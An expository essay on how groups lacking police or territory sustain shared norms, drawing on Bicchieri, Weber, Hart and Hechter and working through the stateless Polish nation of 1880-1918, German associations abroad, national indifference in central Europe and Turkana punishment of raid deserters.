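# How groups without a coercive or territorial core sustain shared norms

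## Organised groups, masses and norms without force

Many groups keep shared rules of conduct although they have no police, no territory and no central body that members accept as entitled to use force on them. Nations have done so under foreign rule, and merchants have done so across borders, beyond the reach of any single court. Professions, trade associations and AI companies now try to do the same. Sociologists, lawyers and economists have offered several explanations, which bear on whether a body with a list of members, fixed roles and procedures keeps its rules better than a large number of people who share only a culture or a belief.

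Suppose a farmer belongs to a people without its own state and sells his farm to a buyer from the nationality that governs the district. The sale is lawful, so no official will punish it. In *Las sociedades de cultura nacional y sus relaciones* (Mexico, 1944), the Polish-born sociologist Florian Znaniecki wrote that when nationalities are in conflict, people may brand such a seller a traitor, and they count it a merit to buy property back from a foreigner.

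The consequences depend on neighbours who have no duty to act. They may stop greeting the farmer, refuse him credit and keep their children away from his. They may also grumble for a month but go on trading with him because they want his business. If he takes the money and moves to a distant city, his new neighbours may never hear that he was called a traitor. If he sold because the bank was about to take the farm anyway, nobody is responsible for deciding whether that excuses him.

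### What makes a rule a norm

The rule against selling is a social norm as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defined the term in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule for a certain type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough people in that population know that the rule exists and applies to those situations, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. Each person must believe that enough others follow the rule, which Bicchieri called an empirical expectation, and that enough others expect her to follow it, which is a normative expectation. Some people have a stronger normative condition and conform only if they think that the others also want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

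A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. By this definition, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone is seen obeying it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, hungry hunter-gatherers who still recognised a duty to return favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt.

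Norms can change what people prefer to do in a simple game where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Someone who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other player does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Bicchieri's norm follower instead ranks joint cooperation first, joint defection second, defecting on a cooperator third, and cooperating with a defector last, so she prefers to do whatever the other player does. When both players rank the outcomes this way, they are in a coordination game, where either joint cooperation or joint defection can persist, depending on what they expect each other to do.

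In a group without police, members who hold such preferences don't need to be watched as long as they think the others are keeping the rule. But they stop keeping it once they conclude that the others have stopped, so a few well-known breaches that nobody responds to may do far more damage by weakening compliance than they do directly.

A sanction is any penalty or reward that others attach to breaking or keeping a norm. Bicchieri listed gossip, open censure, dishonour and ostracism, which means refusing to deal or associate with the offender. Rewards include the credit a man earns by buying a farm back. Sanctions require that somebody notices the behaviour. Bicchieri suggested that norms about private conduct may outlive other norms because few people see a breach, and may then decay very fast once the extent of the cheating becomes public. She also described the opposite error, in which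 most people privately dislike a rule but all obey it because each supposes that the rest believe in it. Outward compliance is therefore weak evidence of support, especially where breaches are easy to hide.

### Disapproval, staff and territory

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (the English version of the first part of *Economy and Society*), the German sociologist Max Weber sorted rules by why people follow them. People follow a mere custom, such as eating a certain kind of breakfast, only out of habit and because being different is inconvenient. A rule is a convention if anyone who breaks it is likely to meet fairly general disapproval that has practical consequences. It is law if a group of people specially tasked with enforcing it will probably use physical or psychological pressure to make offenders comply or to punish them.

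This division depends on whether particular people are appointed to enforce the norm, not on how harsh the penalty is. Weber thought that an informal boycott by a person's own circle could hurt more than any legal punishment, but he still classed it under convention because each person who joins in acts on his own authority. A "friendly admonition" counts as law if a religious sect has appointed particular people to deliver it according to rules. The farmer's neighbours are thus enforcing a convention. If a national committee published the names of sellers and formally threatened them with a boycott, Weber would have called that legal compulsion. His usage sounds odd today, but it rightly draws attention to the important step a trade association takes when it expels a member by a committee's vote, even if no police are involved.

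Weber used the term *Verband*, translated as "corporate group", for a group that limits or closes admission to outsiders and has a head, usually with an administrative staff, whose regular function is to carry out its rules. Such a group exists only as long as particular people can be relied on to carry out those rules when needed. A voluntary association has authority only over those who have joined, while a compulsory association imposes its rules on everyone who meets some criterion, such as birth or residence. Weber called a *Verband* a political organisation when its staff continuously upholds its rules within a territory by using or threatening physical force. He defined a state as a compulsory political organisation that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force.

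A state therefore has a coercive core, a central body with its own staff that members accept as entitled to use force on them. This acceptance matters as much as the force. Weber observed that ruling a considerable number of people normally requires a staff, and that pay and advantage alone do not keep a staff stable. He thought that even habit and personal loyalty, added to material interest, were not reliable enough without a belief that the authority is legitimate. Before a ruler can use a staff to coerce other people, he must secure the staff's own obedience without force. States are therefore more like other groups than they appear, since each depends on a central group that must be held together without coercion.

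### Groups and masses

An organised group is a collectivity with known membership, roles and procedures through which it can act as a whole. In *Basic Problems of Contemporary Sociology*, his presidential address to the American Sociological Society, Znaniecki (1954) described such a group as an integrated system of the roles its members perform. In his account, a few leaders with a common purpose usually gather followers, who then take on definite functions. If the group is to last, some roles must become institutions, so that when the secretary of a scientific association leaves, somebody else becomes secretary. Members can then bring complaints about broken norms to whoever holds the relevant role, even after its original holder has left.

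A mass, by contrast, consists of many people who share a culture or a belief but have no common roles, procedures or roll of members. The term is neutral here, as it was for Znaniecki, who used "masses" for people who take no part in creating and spreading a literary culture and expressly ruled out any judgement of worth or class. A large population is not necessarily a mass. The encyclopedia article *Mass Society* cites older societies with thousands of near-identical villages, which were not mass societies because each village held its own people together. Formal membership is also a poor guide to cohesion. The article describes large formal organisations with a mass character, whose administrators deal with members one by one and whose members have few ties to each other and leave readily when something better turns up.

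Nations are hard to place in this scheme, and Znaniecki developed terms for them. He defined a society as a combination of groups and institutions that successive generations maintain and treat as a single whole. He objected to equating a society with the population of a state. A political society includes only the groups and institutions that a state integrates. Other societies are based on what their participants believe to be a common culture. In a religious society, that culture centres on sacred books and the writings that explain them, and members may live anywhere. A national culture society is based on a mainly secular literature, together with the art, history and customs that its leaders have gathered around it. It has no code of law, no power to tax or confiscate, and no fixed territorial boundary.

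Znaniecki held that a nationality is real only in so far as people believe in it and act on that belief, which is close to Bicchieri's view of norms. His Italian example shows that such belief may achieve little. By the end of the thirteenth century some people already believed that all Italians formed one people, but for centuries they remained a small minority among neighbours who felt loyal to a town or a region. Some of these believers even sided with French, Spanish or German invaders against other Italians, and no one punished them for acting against the idea they shared.

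Znaniecki concluded from such cases that leaders and a sympathetic mass are not enough for steady, regulated action. Many people and small groups must also carry out specialised functions on behalf of the whole, and someone must coordinate them. His main evidence came from Poles under Russian and Prussian rule, who built a dense network of private associations without a state. He granted that a national culture society with no state behind it is helpless where only physical force will work. But he denied that force is the only method or always the best one, especially for long-term aims, and pointed to what religious groups achieve through moral pressure and through hopes and fears about the supernatural. However, princes and courts supported many churches for much of their history, so moral pressure cannot explain all of their success.

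Georges Gurvitch, a Russian-born sociologist who worked in Paris, argued in a 1941 essay that mass, community and communion are three degrees of closeness rather than separate kinds of group. Virtually any real group contains all three in varying proportions. *Mass, Community, Communion* (Gurvitch and Zagirnyak, 2023) prints the English text of the essay beside a Russian translation. In the mass, people's minds meet only at the surface, as among the unemployed who recognise that they are in the same situation, or the readers of one newspaper. In a community, members share a large part of what they want and believe. Communion goes deepest and seldom lasts. A crowd can reach it for a few minutes while pulling someone out of danger.

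Gurvitch also made the counterintuitive claim that social pressure on the individual is strongest in the mass and almost absent in communion. People who want the same thing at the deepest level do not feel pushed, while people with only superficial ties experience the rest of the collectivity as external. If he was right, one should ask how much of a group and how much of a mass is present, and when, rather than which of the two a collectivity is.

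Gurvitch based his argument on a description of experience, without measurement, and by pressure he meant what members feel. A norm is tested when a member wants to break it, and by then the deep agreement of communion has already failed. Gurvitch also distinguished sanctions from mere pressure and assigned sanctions to organised structures. The contrast between organised group and mass therefore still holds as a difference in structure. He rightly adds that one body of people may contain both, and that a committee's members may be united only superficially.

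### Why enforcement is hard without a centre

Suppose that the farmer's neighbours all disapprove of the sale and would all gain if shunning him deterred the next seller. It still does not follow that anyone will shun him. Let each of N members gain b when someone punishes an offender, and let punishing cost the punisher c. The group as a whole gains Nb − c, while the punisher's own balance is b − c. Whenever c lies between b and Nb, punishment is good for the group and bad for whoever carries it out. With a hundred neighbours, a gain of 1 each and a cost of 5, the group comes out 95 ahead and the punisher 4 behind. This is the second-order free-rider problem: everyone gains when offenders are punished, but each person would rather leave the punishing to others. (The first-order problem is the temptation to break the rule while others keep it.)

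One remedy is to punish people who fail to punish cheats. Robert Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, tested this in a computer simulation. The norm tended to collapse when players could punish only cheats, but it held when they could also punish anyone who saw cheating and did not punish it. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and found that running it longer or slightly changing its settings could reverse the result. The remedy also raises the question of who will punish those who fail to punish the bystanders.

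Sanctions that demand little of the punisher offer a more promising solution. Gossip takes little effort, and many people enjoy it. Someone who refuses to trade with a known swindler protects himself, and loses nothing if he would otherwise have been swindled. The land seller is a harder case because he may be an honest customer, and a shopkeeper who turns him away gives up a profit for the sake of the nation. Ostracism should therefore work better when the offence shows that the offender is dangerous to deal with than when it offends only against a common cause. An organised group can also appoint and pay someone to punish offenders. It must then make members pay their dues, which raises the original problem again, though dues are easier to count than acts of disapproval.

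The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *The Concept of Law*, approached the matter from the side of the rules. He imagined a society that has rules of conduct and general social pressure to obey them, but no officials of any kind, and he found three defects in it:

- **Uncertainty.** When people doubt what the rules are or how far one of them reaches, they have no text or authority that could settle the doubt. Nobody can say whether leasing the farm for ninety years counts as selling it.
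- **Slowness to change.** Rules grow and decay as habits do. No one can repeal a rule on purpose when circumstances alter.
- **Inefficient pressure.** Quarrels over whether someone broke a rule may go on for ever, because no one has the authority to end them, and punishment falls to the injured party or to the community at large. This wastes effort and can feed vendettas.

Hart thought that only a small community, closely tied by kinship and belief and living in stable conditions, could manage on such terms. His remedies were a rule for identifying which rules are valid, rules for changing them, and rules that empower someone to judge breaches. None of these inherently requires force. A body with no police can publish a code, amend it at an annual meeting and appoint a panel to hear complaints. Hart thought that having no one to rule authoritatively on breaches was a much more serious defect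 than having no central monopoly of punishment, and he noted that many societies remedied the first long before the second. Organisation can therefore remove most of the defects he described, though a member may still ignore a verdict.

In *Principles of Group Solidarity*, the sociologist Michael Hechter (1987) measured solidarity by the share of their own resources that members give to the group's ends without being paid for it. He predicted that solidarity rises with members' dependence on the group and the group's capacity to control them. Members are more dependent when they would find it harder to get elsewhere what the group gives them. This happens when substitutes are few or little known, when moving is expensive and when personal ties are strong. The group controls members by monitoring what they do and sanctioning those who fall short. Dependence limits how much the group can demand,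 and control determines how much of that members contribute, so a group that lacks either will get little.

This theory shows that groups are vulnerable to exit, because a group has no hold over a member who loses nothing by leaving. Weber's remarks on closed groups partly explain how groups can keep their members. Guilds and similar bodies restricted entry to protect their standing or to keep scarce customers to themselves, and this exclusiveness made membership worth having. Such a group can punish members simply by withdrawing what it controls. It may also use that power to keep prices up or shut out rivals, and Hechter's theory does not require a solidary group to serve anyone outside it.

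Under the theory, organised groups do not always have an advantage over unorganised ones. Offices, records and inspections improve control, but they do not by themselves make members dependent on the group. A well-run club whose members can resign by letter may have less hold on them than an unorganised ethnic minority has on people who would lose their relatives and language by leaving.

Hechter and Bicchieri also disagree about what happens when monitoring lapses. On Hechter's account, compliance should soon fall, whereas on Bicchieri's, members who follow the norm out of a felt obligation should keep doing so as long as they believe the others do, and compliance should fall when news of breaches spreads. Groups that cannot monitor their members closely are the best place to look for this difference.

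### Force without a centre

Members of a group without a coercive core may still use force on one another, with no centre to direct them. Turkana herders in East Africa, for example, beat men who desert on a raid. The feud is the classic form of such force, and Weber had trouble classifying it. He put the clan that pursues blood revenge under rules on the extreme borderline of law, but elsewhere in the same chapter he gave blood revenge as an example of regulation by convention. Similarly, an injured state may retaliate against another with an army, but no staff above the states enforces the rules between them.

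The reverse is also common. A church or a professional body may have a full staff, written rules and a tribunal, yet be able to do nothing worse to an offender than censure or expel him. Confusing organisation with force leads to mistakes about why people follow a norm. Herders who keep a rule because they fear a beating are not evidence for the power of disapproval. Similarly, a professional body's tribunal deserves only part of the credit if members obey because a court would otherwise act. Courts, regulators, funders and insurers can all add force to a group's own sanctions, and their influence is easy to overlook because it may work even when no one invokes it.

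### Five questions

To find out how a particular group keeps its norms, one can ask:

1. **Who states the norm and rules on breaches?** Hart's uncertainty arises where nobody does. The farmer faces a hundred neighbours with a hundred opinions on whether debt excuses a sale.
2. **How do breaches come to light?** A new owner ploughing the field is hard to miss. Other norms concern things done in private, where the group depends on inspection, on records or on someone who tells.
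3. **Who imposes the cost?** It may be the injured party, every member separately, or a staff with that task. The answer shows how the group copes with the second-order free-rider problem, if it does.
4. **What does the offender stand to lose?** This is Hechter's dependence, seen from the offender's side. It is large for a farmer who means to stay in the village and small for one who has already bought a ticket.
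5. **What outside force stands behind the group?** A court may enforce the group's decisions, or a regulator may threaten to step in if the group does nothing. Outside force can also work against a norm: if the farmer's neighbours try to keep the buyer off the land, the police will come to the buyer's aid.

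## The Polish nation without a state, 1880 to 1918

Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland in the late eighteenth century, and an independent Polish state did not return until 1918. By the 1880s the Poles under Russian and Prussian rule had no active part in governing the provinces where they lived. They had no police or courts of their own, and the governments that controlled the schools were trying to turn Polish children into Russians or Germans. Yet within a few years of independence the Poles had built a working modern state. Znaniecki thought this was possible only because they had already organised themselves as a nation.

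Znaniecki had known some of that organisation in his youth. *Florian Znaniecki's Culturalistic Sociology of Nation* (Poniedziałek, 2022) describes how he attended a Russian secondary school in Warsaw, where an underground community of pupils educated one another and steered him towards Polish literature, philosophy and history. His account therefore has some value as first-hand testimony, but taking part also gave him reasons to think well of the network.

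### From a few writers to a people

Znaniecki compared several national cultures, chiefly the French, German, Polish, Italian and Russian, and found that each was started by a small number of people whom no government, church or ruling class had appointed. Writers recorded folk poems and legends and built a literary language that partly united and partly replaced similar dialects. Historians reconstructed or created a common past. Jurists and moralists tried to merge regional customs into one system of norms, and economic leaders tried to make the regions less dependent on foreigners.

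Each leader attracted voluntary followers, and these circles gradually merged into an intellectual elite. The elite had help from patrons, his term for people who used their existing institutional power on the leaders' behalf. A prince or a bishop might support writers, and a statesman might help set up popular schools. Even a nation that formed without its own state could therefore draw on the power of existing states and churches.

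The leaders then had to convince everyone else that all these people were one nation. Propagandists persuaded adults that they were Poles first, and Silesians, nobles or workers second. Znaniecki compared this to religious indoctrination and suspected that the leaders had unknowingly copied it from the churches. Children learned the literary language, the geography of the homeland and an idealised version of its history.

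The leaders also decided who counted as a member, and they used no consistent test. Italians who could barely understand one another's dialects belonged to one nation, while fairly small differences of dialect separated Czechs from Slovaks. Where Poles and Russians lived side by side in the tsar's empire, both sides treated Catholics as Polish and Orthodox believers as Russian. Anyone who met the local test had both a right and a duty to belong, so national norms bound people who had never agreed to join. In a mixed district, for example, neighbours could hold a peasant to Polish norms because he had been baptised Catholic.

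*Koncepcja narodu w myśli Floriana Znanieckiego* (Krzysztof Brzechczyn, 2024) describes the four phases of the sequence in Znaniecki's later book *Modern Nationalities* (1952). First, independent leaders appear. They then form a close intellectual community with their followers and patrons. That community creates institutions such as learned societies and schools, and national culture then spreads through the population. On this account, considerable organisation exists before most people have any national feeling.

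### Why a like-minded mass is not enough

A few admired leaders and several million people who feel Polish might produce a day of mourning or a riot. Znaniecki argued that sustained collective action also requires small groups with specialised tasks, which work under the stated or implied sanctions of the larger group.

He borrowed the reasoning from the study of states. Scholars knew that a state worked through many specialised bodies and was more than a government facing "the people" as a mass. But they assumed that a nation had no organisation except what a nation-state gave it. He considered this a mistake with serious practical results, since it led those planning the peace in 1944 to deal only with relations between states.

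The Russian and Prussian governments tried to stop Poles from associating for national purposes, but Poles set up economic cooperatives, religious brotherhoods, reading and scientific circles, political groups and eventually military ones. Only a small proportion, mostly economic associations, gained legal recognition. Most were small and informal, and many were secret. Those that joined into larger associations had to do so without regular agreements. Nobody counted them, but by one estimate there were tens of thousands.

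Many of these groups had a national task besides their ordinary one. Some organised Polish voters and subjects into parties that slightly influenced the Russian and German governments, and others tried to interest foreign opinion in the Polish question. Some secretly prepared for an uprising in case the European situation became favourable. Groups in the Russian and Prussian territories also cooperated, often but irregularly, with each other and with Poles under Austria. Class interests divided the Poles, but in his judgement no class was organised or powerful enough to stop the groups from growing together.

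Education was his most detailed example. The Russian and Prussian authorities ran or controlled the existing schools, allowed them to teach only Russian or German culture, and staffed them almost entirely with Russians and Germans. So Polish families with some education taught their own children, and thousands of volunteers taught the children of uneducated neighbours, often in secret. In many villages, an adult who could barely read guided other adults trying to learn. Pupils formed secret self-education societies in almost every secondary school in Polish territory, and Polish students did the same, privately, at every European university where about twenty of them had enrolled.

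The volunteers' results were mixed. By 1918, German literary education was more widespread and more advanced than Polish literary education among the Polish inhabitants of Prussia, so the volunteers had been less successful than the Prussian schools. By the same standards, they were more successful than the Russian schools in the Congress Kingdom, the central part of Russian Poland. Znaniecki gave no literacy figures for either comparison, and the second is weaker evidence of the volunteers' success if the Russian schools were poor.

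He added in a footnote that the Prussian schools had completely failed to make their Polish pupils loyal to the German nation. Children could learn to read Goethe from a Prussian teacher and still consider themselves Poles. The Prussian schools were better at teaching knowledge, but allegiance matters more for whether people obey a nation's norms.

Teaching a neighbour's child in secret took time and carried some risk, while all Poles shared in whatever the nation gained from it. This is the same free-rider problem that makes punishment hard to organise, and Znaniecki did not explain how the volunteers overcame it. The small size of their groups probably helped. In a circle of ten, unlike in a nation of millions, everyone notices when a member stops coming, and he loses the company and respect of people he knows.

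The Soviet government's later actions also support the argument. After it took eastern Poland in 1939, as Znaniecki described, it removed the leaders, destroyed the educated middle class that had supplied most of the active members, and dissolved the groups that had carried on national life. It also deported Poles in large numbers. Even with complete military control, the government evidently thought it had to break up the organisation as well as forbid the belief, although its class ideology also gave it reasons to attack the same people.

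### Traitors, contributions and boycotts

The network's sanctions rested on a belief about property. Znaniecki observed that a nationality regards all its members' wealth as morally its own, whoever holds the legal title. People could therefore call a farmer a traitor for selling his own land.

Two other demands were based on the same idea. Since the nation could not levy taxes, it expected members to acknowledge its claim by giving money to common causes. When it declared a boycott of foreign goods, it expected everyone to take part, even at a loss. Znaniecki also noted that members learn prejudices against particular foreign groups as children and expect one another to hold them. In Bicchieri's terms, this is a normative expectation about attitudes, and it makes it easier to see buying from those groups as a sign of disloyalty.

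How far people complied is much less clear. He admitted that the wish for profit was often stronger than national solidarity in particular cases, but maintained that solidarity always prevailed across the group in the long run. He offered no evidence for this, and did not describe any seller whom neighbours punished or estimate how many Poles kept to a boycott. His evidence that small groups could provide schooling is therefore much better than his evidence that they could punish.

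The three norms also differed in how easy they were to enforce. A land sale was public, and the seller usually had neighbours whose opinion he had cared about all his life. The treasurer of a small association knew who had paid. A boycott was harder to enforce because a customer could slip into a German shop in the next town. An association could expel its own members, but nobody could rule on any of these norms on behalf of all Poles, for example by declaring a certain shop acceptable.

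Outside force mostly favoured the offender, since a Russian or Prussian court would uphold the seller's contract. Poles formed armed groups, but Znaniecki thought they could never match a state's force and mainly affected national morale.

### Germans abroad and the Reich

A network of this kind can survive while its purpose changes. Znaniecki's second example was the German communities scattered across Europe and the Americas. A century before he wrote, a German colony abroad rarely remained part of German society, even if it kept its language for generations. By his time, most had close ties with Germany and with one another. Local groups, many of them branches of larger associations, had built these ties by teaching German literature, encouraging solidarity with the nation as a whole, and promoting German trade and prestige. He thought the German case was more developed than any other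 except the Jewish diaspora, mainly because an unusually large share of German emigrants were intellectuals or came from the middle class.

At first this cultural loyalty did not conflict with the emigrants' duties to their countries of citizenship. After the founding of the German Reich in 1871, its governments tried to use the associations for political ends and encouraged new ones. The Nazis greatly expanded this effort, and by 1936 official Reich bodies had made contact with 46,000 associations of Germans abroad.

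Few of the members were still subjects of the Reich, so it could not simply give them orders. Znaniecki concluded that they cooperated because they felt attached to German culture and believed that the interests of the German state and the German nation were the same. He noted that the policy failed with people of German descent who had assimilated into another nation, and with some German leaders abroad, who actively opposed the Nazis because they thought the regime was harming German culture.

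He was writing during the war against Germany and did not give evidence that the policy had succeeded. The 46,000 contacts indicate how many associations the Reich reached, but not how many did as it asked. But the example does reveal a weakness of organised groups. An official in Berlin can write to an association, which has a secretary and an address, but not to a mass of emigrants who merely speak German at home. The Poles' small groups were hard for a hostile government to find because so many were secret, whereas the German associations were open to a government that many members regarded as their own.

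Znaniecki expected any national society that gained control of a state to change in a similar way. Its leaders would gradually become authoritarian rulers who used force to supplement voluntary cooperation and prevent internal divisions. He described this as a change from voluntary to disciplinary organisation, driven by conflict with other nations.

### People who declined to join

Historians of central Europe have since asked how many people took any part in such a nation. In *Imagined Noncommunities*, Tara Zahra (2017) proposed "national indifference" as a subject of study in its own right. A draft of the article, *Imagined Non-Communities*, describes several forms of it. Some people in the Habsburg Empire said they were neither Czech nor German, and others changed sides when it suited them. A larger number may have accepted a national label but ignored nationalists' demands.

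Those demands were heavy. A loyal German in the Bohemian lands was supposed to shop only in German stores, marry a German, hire German servants, join German choirs and fire companies, give money regularly and send the children only to German schools. Zahra was not surprised that few people lived like this. Many chose whichever side offered them more benefits. Czech and German organisations tried to fill their classrooms by offering parents generous welfare payments. When a bilingual sugar worker had to explain his national loyalty in 1948, he answered, "It is a matter of who is giving more."

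The 1921 census in Czechoslovakia showed a similar shift. It counted 400,000 fewer German speakers than before, and in some towns, including Budweis, up to half of those who had registered as Germans no longer did so. War deaths, emigration, official pressure and a new Jewish category on the form account for part of the fall. Zahra attributes most of the rest to people who saw advantages in belonging to the nation that now controlled the state.

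Pieter Judson reached a compatible conclusion in *Guardians of the Nation* (2006), a study of the language frontiers of imperial Austria. He found that nationalist activists there had to work hard to interest villagers in a conflict the activists described as ancient.

Most of this research concerns Habsburg lands, while Znaniecki's Poles lived under Russia and Prussia. A similar case comes from Upper Silesia, which was Prussian until after the First World War. A 1922 agreement between Poland and Germany gave German children there the right to German-language elementary schools, and the two sides then disputed which children were German. As Zahra recounts, the League of Nations ruled in 1927 that any child who understood German well enough to follow the lessons could enrol, and a commission under a Swiss education expert tested the doubtful cases. Polish officials called the children Germanised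 Poles, while German activists called them Polonised Germans. Judges at the World Court rejected both descriptions and accepted that the facts did not clearly show which group many people in the region belonged to.

Znaniecki could have accommodated some of this, since he thought a nation's reality depended on belief in it. He also mentioned "nationally indifferent" White Ruthenians, now usually called Belarusians, whom both Russians and Poles tried to absorb. But he generally treated such people as not yet conscious of their nationality. Zahra argues that indifference was often a response to modern mass politics, which means that these people had heard the nationalists' case and rejected it. Znaniecki's account has more trouble explaining them, because more propaganda would not necessarily have won them over.

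The Bohemian case also fits Hechter's theory of dependence. A parent who could get schooling and welfare from either of two national organisations did not depend much on either. Competition between the organisations made it easy to leave. Nationalists denounced "renegades" and "amphibians", but the benefits they themselves offered gave people a reason to switch sides.

Based on similar cases, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker warned against assuming that every ethnic label refers to a group. His essay *Ethnicity without Groups*, which Zahra quotes, proposes treating "groupness" as an event that may or may not happen. Strong groupness may fail to appear even when political entrepreneurs work for it and elites are in bitter conflict. Brubaker found that most Hungarians and Romanians in the Romanian city of Cluj were largely indifferent to politics and did not think about their everyday problems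 in ethnic terms, although politicians spoke about little else.

The warning limits what we can conclude from the number of Polish associations. If there were 50,000 of them with twenty members each, and nobody belonged to two, they would have had a million members among more than ten million Poles. These members may well have organised the rest at important moments, but we cannot infer that from a count of associations, because the count leaves out people who took no part in national life. Zahra points out that such people leave few traces in archives, and that nationalist newspapers could report a drunken brawl as a battle for national survival.

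Brubaker's warning is compatible with Znaniecki's central argument and in one way strengthens it. If most people are indifferent most of the time, the organised minority explains more of what a nation does and shared culture even less. But the warning undermines any claim that the sanctions bound "the Poles" as a whole. They probably bound the members of the associations and those who lived close to them.

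### Can schools and states make a nation?

The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner argued that nationalism creates nations, rather than the reverse, and his theory gives national leaders little credit. As Brzechczyn summarises it, rulers in agrarian societies live apart from the peasants, and peasant communities live apart from one another, so cultural differences among them help keep the order stable. Industrial society needs people who can move between places and occupations, so it needs them to share a culture, which military service and universal schooling produce. Nationalist ideology then gives villagers who have moved to a town a claim to equal treatment in politics, education and work.

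If he was right, the secret Polish lessons played a minor part and mass schooling the main one. Znaniecki moved some way towards this view. By 1952, according to Brzechczyn, he considered compulsory schooling the most effective means of spreading a national culture, especially through lessons in history, geography and the native language. The Prussian schools' success in teaching German also shows that a state can do much that volunteers cannot.

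But those schools were compulsory, well organised and run by an industrial state, and their Polish pupils did not become Germans. Brzechczyn adds that twentieth-century governments spent years promoting Czechoslovak, Yugoslav and Soviet nations, and that all three states broke up along older national lines after 1989. The Scots, Welsh, Basques and Bretons have remained distinct peoples as the countries they live in modernised.

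Gellner's theory can accommodate part of this objection. He thought nationalists choose their cultural materials rather arbitrarily, so his theory predicts that an industrial society will have a uniform culture, but not which one. Industry and schooling may therefore help explain why millions of peasants came to need a literary culture at all, while families, secret circles and volunteer teachers may help explain why so many in Prussian Poland gave their loyalty to the Polish one.

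Another difficulty, raised by Poniedziałek, is that the Polish nation, or a forerunner of it made up of the nobility, had lived within a state from the Middle Ages until the end of the eighteenth century. The Poles of 1880 therefore inherited memories of independence and a political tradition that this state had helped to create. Their case shows that a nation can outlive its state, but not that culture alone can build a nation. By Znaniecki's own account, the uneducated majority of Ukrainians, who had no comparable recent state to remember, were still nationally passive when the Bolsheviks took power.

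### The minorities of the new Poland

After 1918 the Polish state took over much of the work of private groups, above all the schooling of children in Polish culture. Many groups carried on independently, and new ones formed. But about a third of the new state's citizens were not Polish, and Znaniecki acknowledged that in twenty years the state failed to win their active cooperation. Like Prussia before it, the state had police, courts and compulsory schools, and it had similarly little success in gaining the loyalty of people who belonged to other nations.

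He blamed relations that were older than the state. For half a century Poles had clashed with neighbouring Germans, Ukrainians and Lithuanians more than they had cooperated with them. Jews and Poles had cooperated for centuries, but he thought that relations worsened in the late nineteenth century, when Jews expelled from central Russia by the tsarist government moved in. Poles' quarrels with White Ruthenians were more about class. He inferred that a common state cannot create cooperation between nations, and can keep cultural conflict from dividing it only if they built it together.

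The new state's conduct is another possible explanation. Poniedziałek reports that by the late 1930s its nationalist leaders were discriminating against the minorities, who made up just over 31% of citizens, and brutally repressing Ukrainians. Universities restricted the number of Jewish students, and nationalist lecturers and students forced those who were admitted to sit apart. Znaniecki protested against both practices.

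The two explanations are compatible, because the older conflicts had shaped the norms that Poles brought into the state. In districts where Poles competed with Germans or Ukrainians for land, a rule against selling it to foreigners had helped hold a stateless people together. After 1918, many of the buyers the rule was meant to exclude were fellow citizens.

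## Turkana herders who punish deserters without a central authority

Znaniecki described no actual punishment of a Polish land seller, but anthropologists have much better evidence about punishment among the Turkana, nomadic herders on the dry savanna of northern Kenya. Estimates of their number range from half a million to a million. They share a language and customs, and senior men settle their disputes, but no leader has the authority to force anyone to fight. Several hundred Turkana men at a time, many of them strangers to one another, still set out together to raid the livestock of neighbouring peoples, and those who run away risk a beating.

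### Desertion on cattle raids

Turkana men raid in two ways. Sometimes a few men look for poorly guarded animals and try to avoid a fight, and each gains about three cows on average. In a force raid, men from several settlements gather and expect combat. These parties average 315 men, and each man gains about eleven cows but has a 1% chance of dying. A man who goes on twenty force raids therefore has roughly an 18% chance of dying in one of them.

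This gives each man a reason to hang back. One fighter hardly affects whether 315 men win, but staying at the rear greatly improves his own chance of survival. If everyone reasoned this way, the raid would fail.

In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) concluded from a sample of 88 recent raids that Turkana men follow the group's norms partly because they fear punishment. Mathew collected the data during nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, according to the study's *Supporting Information*. She worked in a town near the ethnic border because raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous, and her assistants recruited herders who had come in to trade, visit relatives or water their animals. They did not recruit Turkana who lived in the town, who had left herding for school and other work or had lost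 their livelihood to drought, disease or raids. The figures therefore describe men who still depended on other herders and had more to lose from a bad reputation than those who had left herding.

Mathew and Boyd interviewed 118 men, according to the news report *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011). In 43% of raids, at least one man deserted before the fighting, and in 45%, somebody behaved badly enough during the raid to deserve punishment.

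These rates can make the Turkana seem less disciplined than they are. One deserter in a party of 315 is about a third of 1% of the men, and more than half of the raids had no deserters. The rates also measure how often men offended, not how often they were beaten. Mathew and Boyd found that the community punishes cowards and deserters, but a man who runs away is not certain to be beaten.

### From accusation to beating

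Suppose a raider turns back as the fighting starts. Nobody has to investigate, because the men around him see that he has gone and tell people at home, who begin to criticise him. His age-mates are then responsible for dealing with the matter. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, described age-mates as a close group of men born within four to seven years of one another. They herd, raid and attend gatherings together.

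Turkana regard the punishment of a deserter as legitimate only if people have agreed on it together and the right group carries it out. If they agree that he was a coward, his age-mates may tie him to a tree and beat him, and they may also fine him. People may also be less willing to help him when he is next in need.

The Turkana punish cowards by force without having a coercive core. The men who beat a coward are his equals and hold no office, and he may help to beat one of them after the next raid. No ruler authorises the beating, and the Kenyan state has no part in it. Disapproval still matters because it starts the process and determines who may use force.

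The Turkana are not a pure mass either, because although hundreds of thousands of people share the norm, a small group whose members know one another carries out the punishment. Custom determines in advance which group that is. Polish national norms also depended on small circles. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* uses the Turkana to illustrate a middle ground between casual punishment by bystanders and a publicly funded police force, where outsiders to a dispute may punish in an organised way without a common fund to pay for it.

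The age-mates may not really be outsiders. Mathew and Boyd treated them as third parties, people whom the offence did not directly harm. But men of the same age and region also form the basic units of a raid, so some of those who beat a coward may be men he left exposed. They have a grievance, and they need to know whether he will stand beside them next time. This makes their willingness to punish less puzzling. It also suggests that the Turkana method may work less well for offences that harm nobody in particular.

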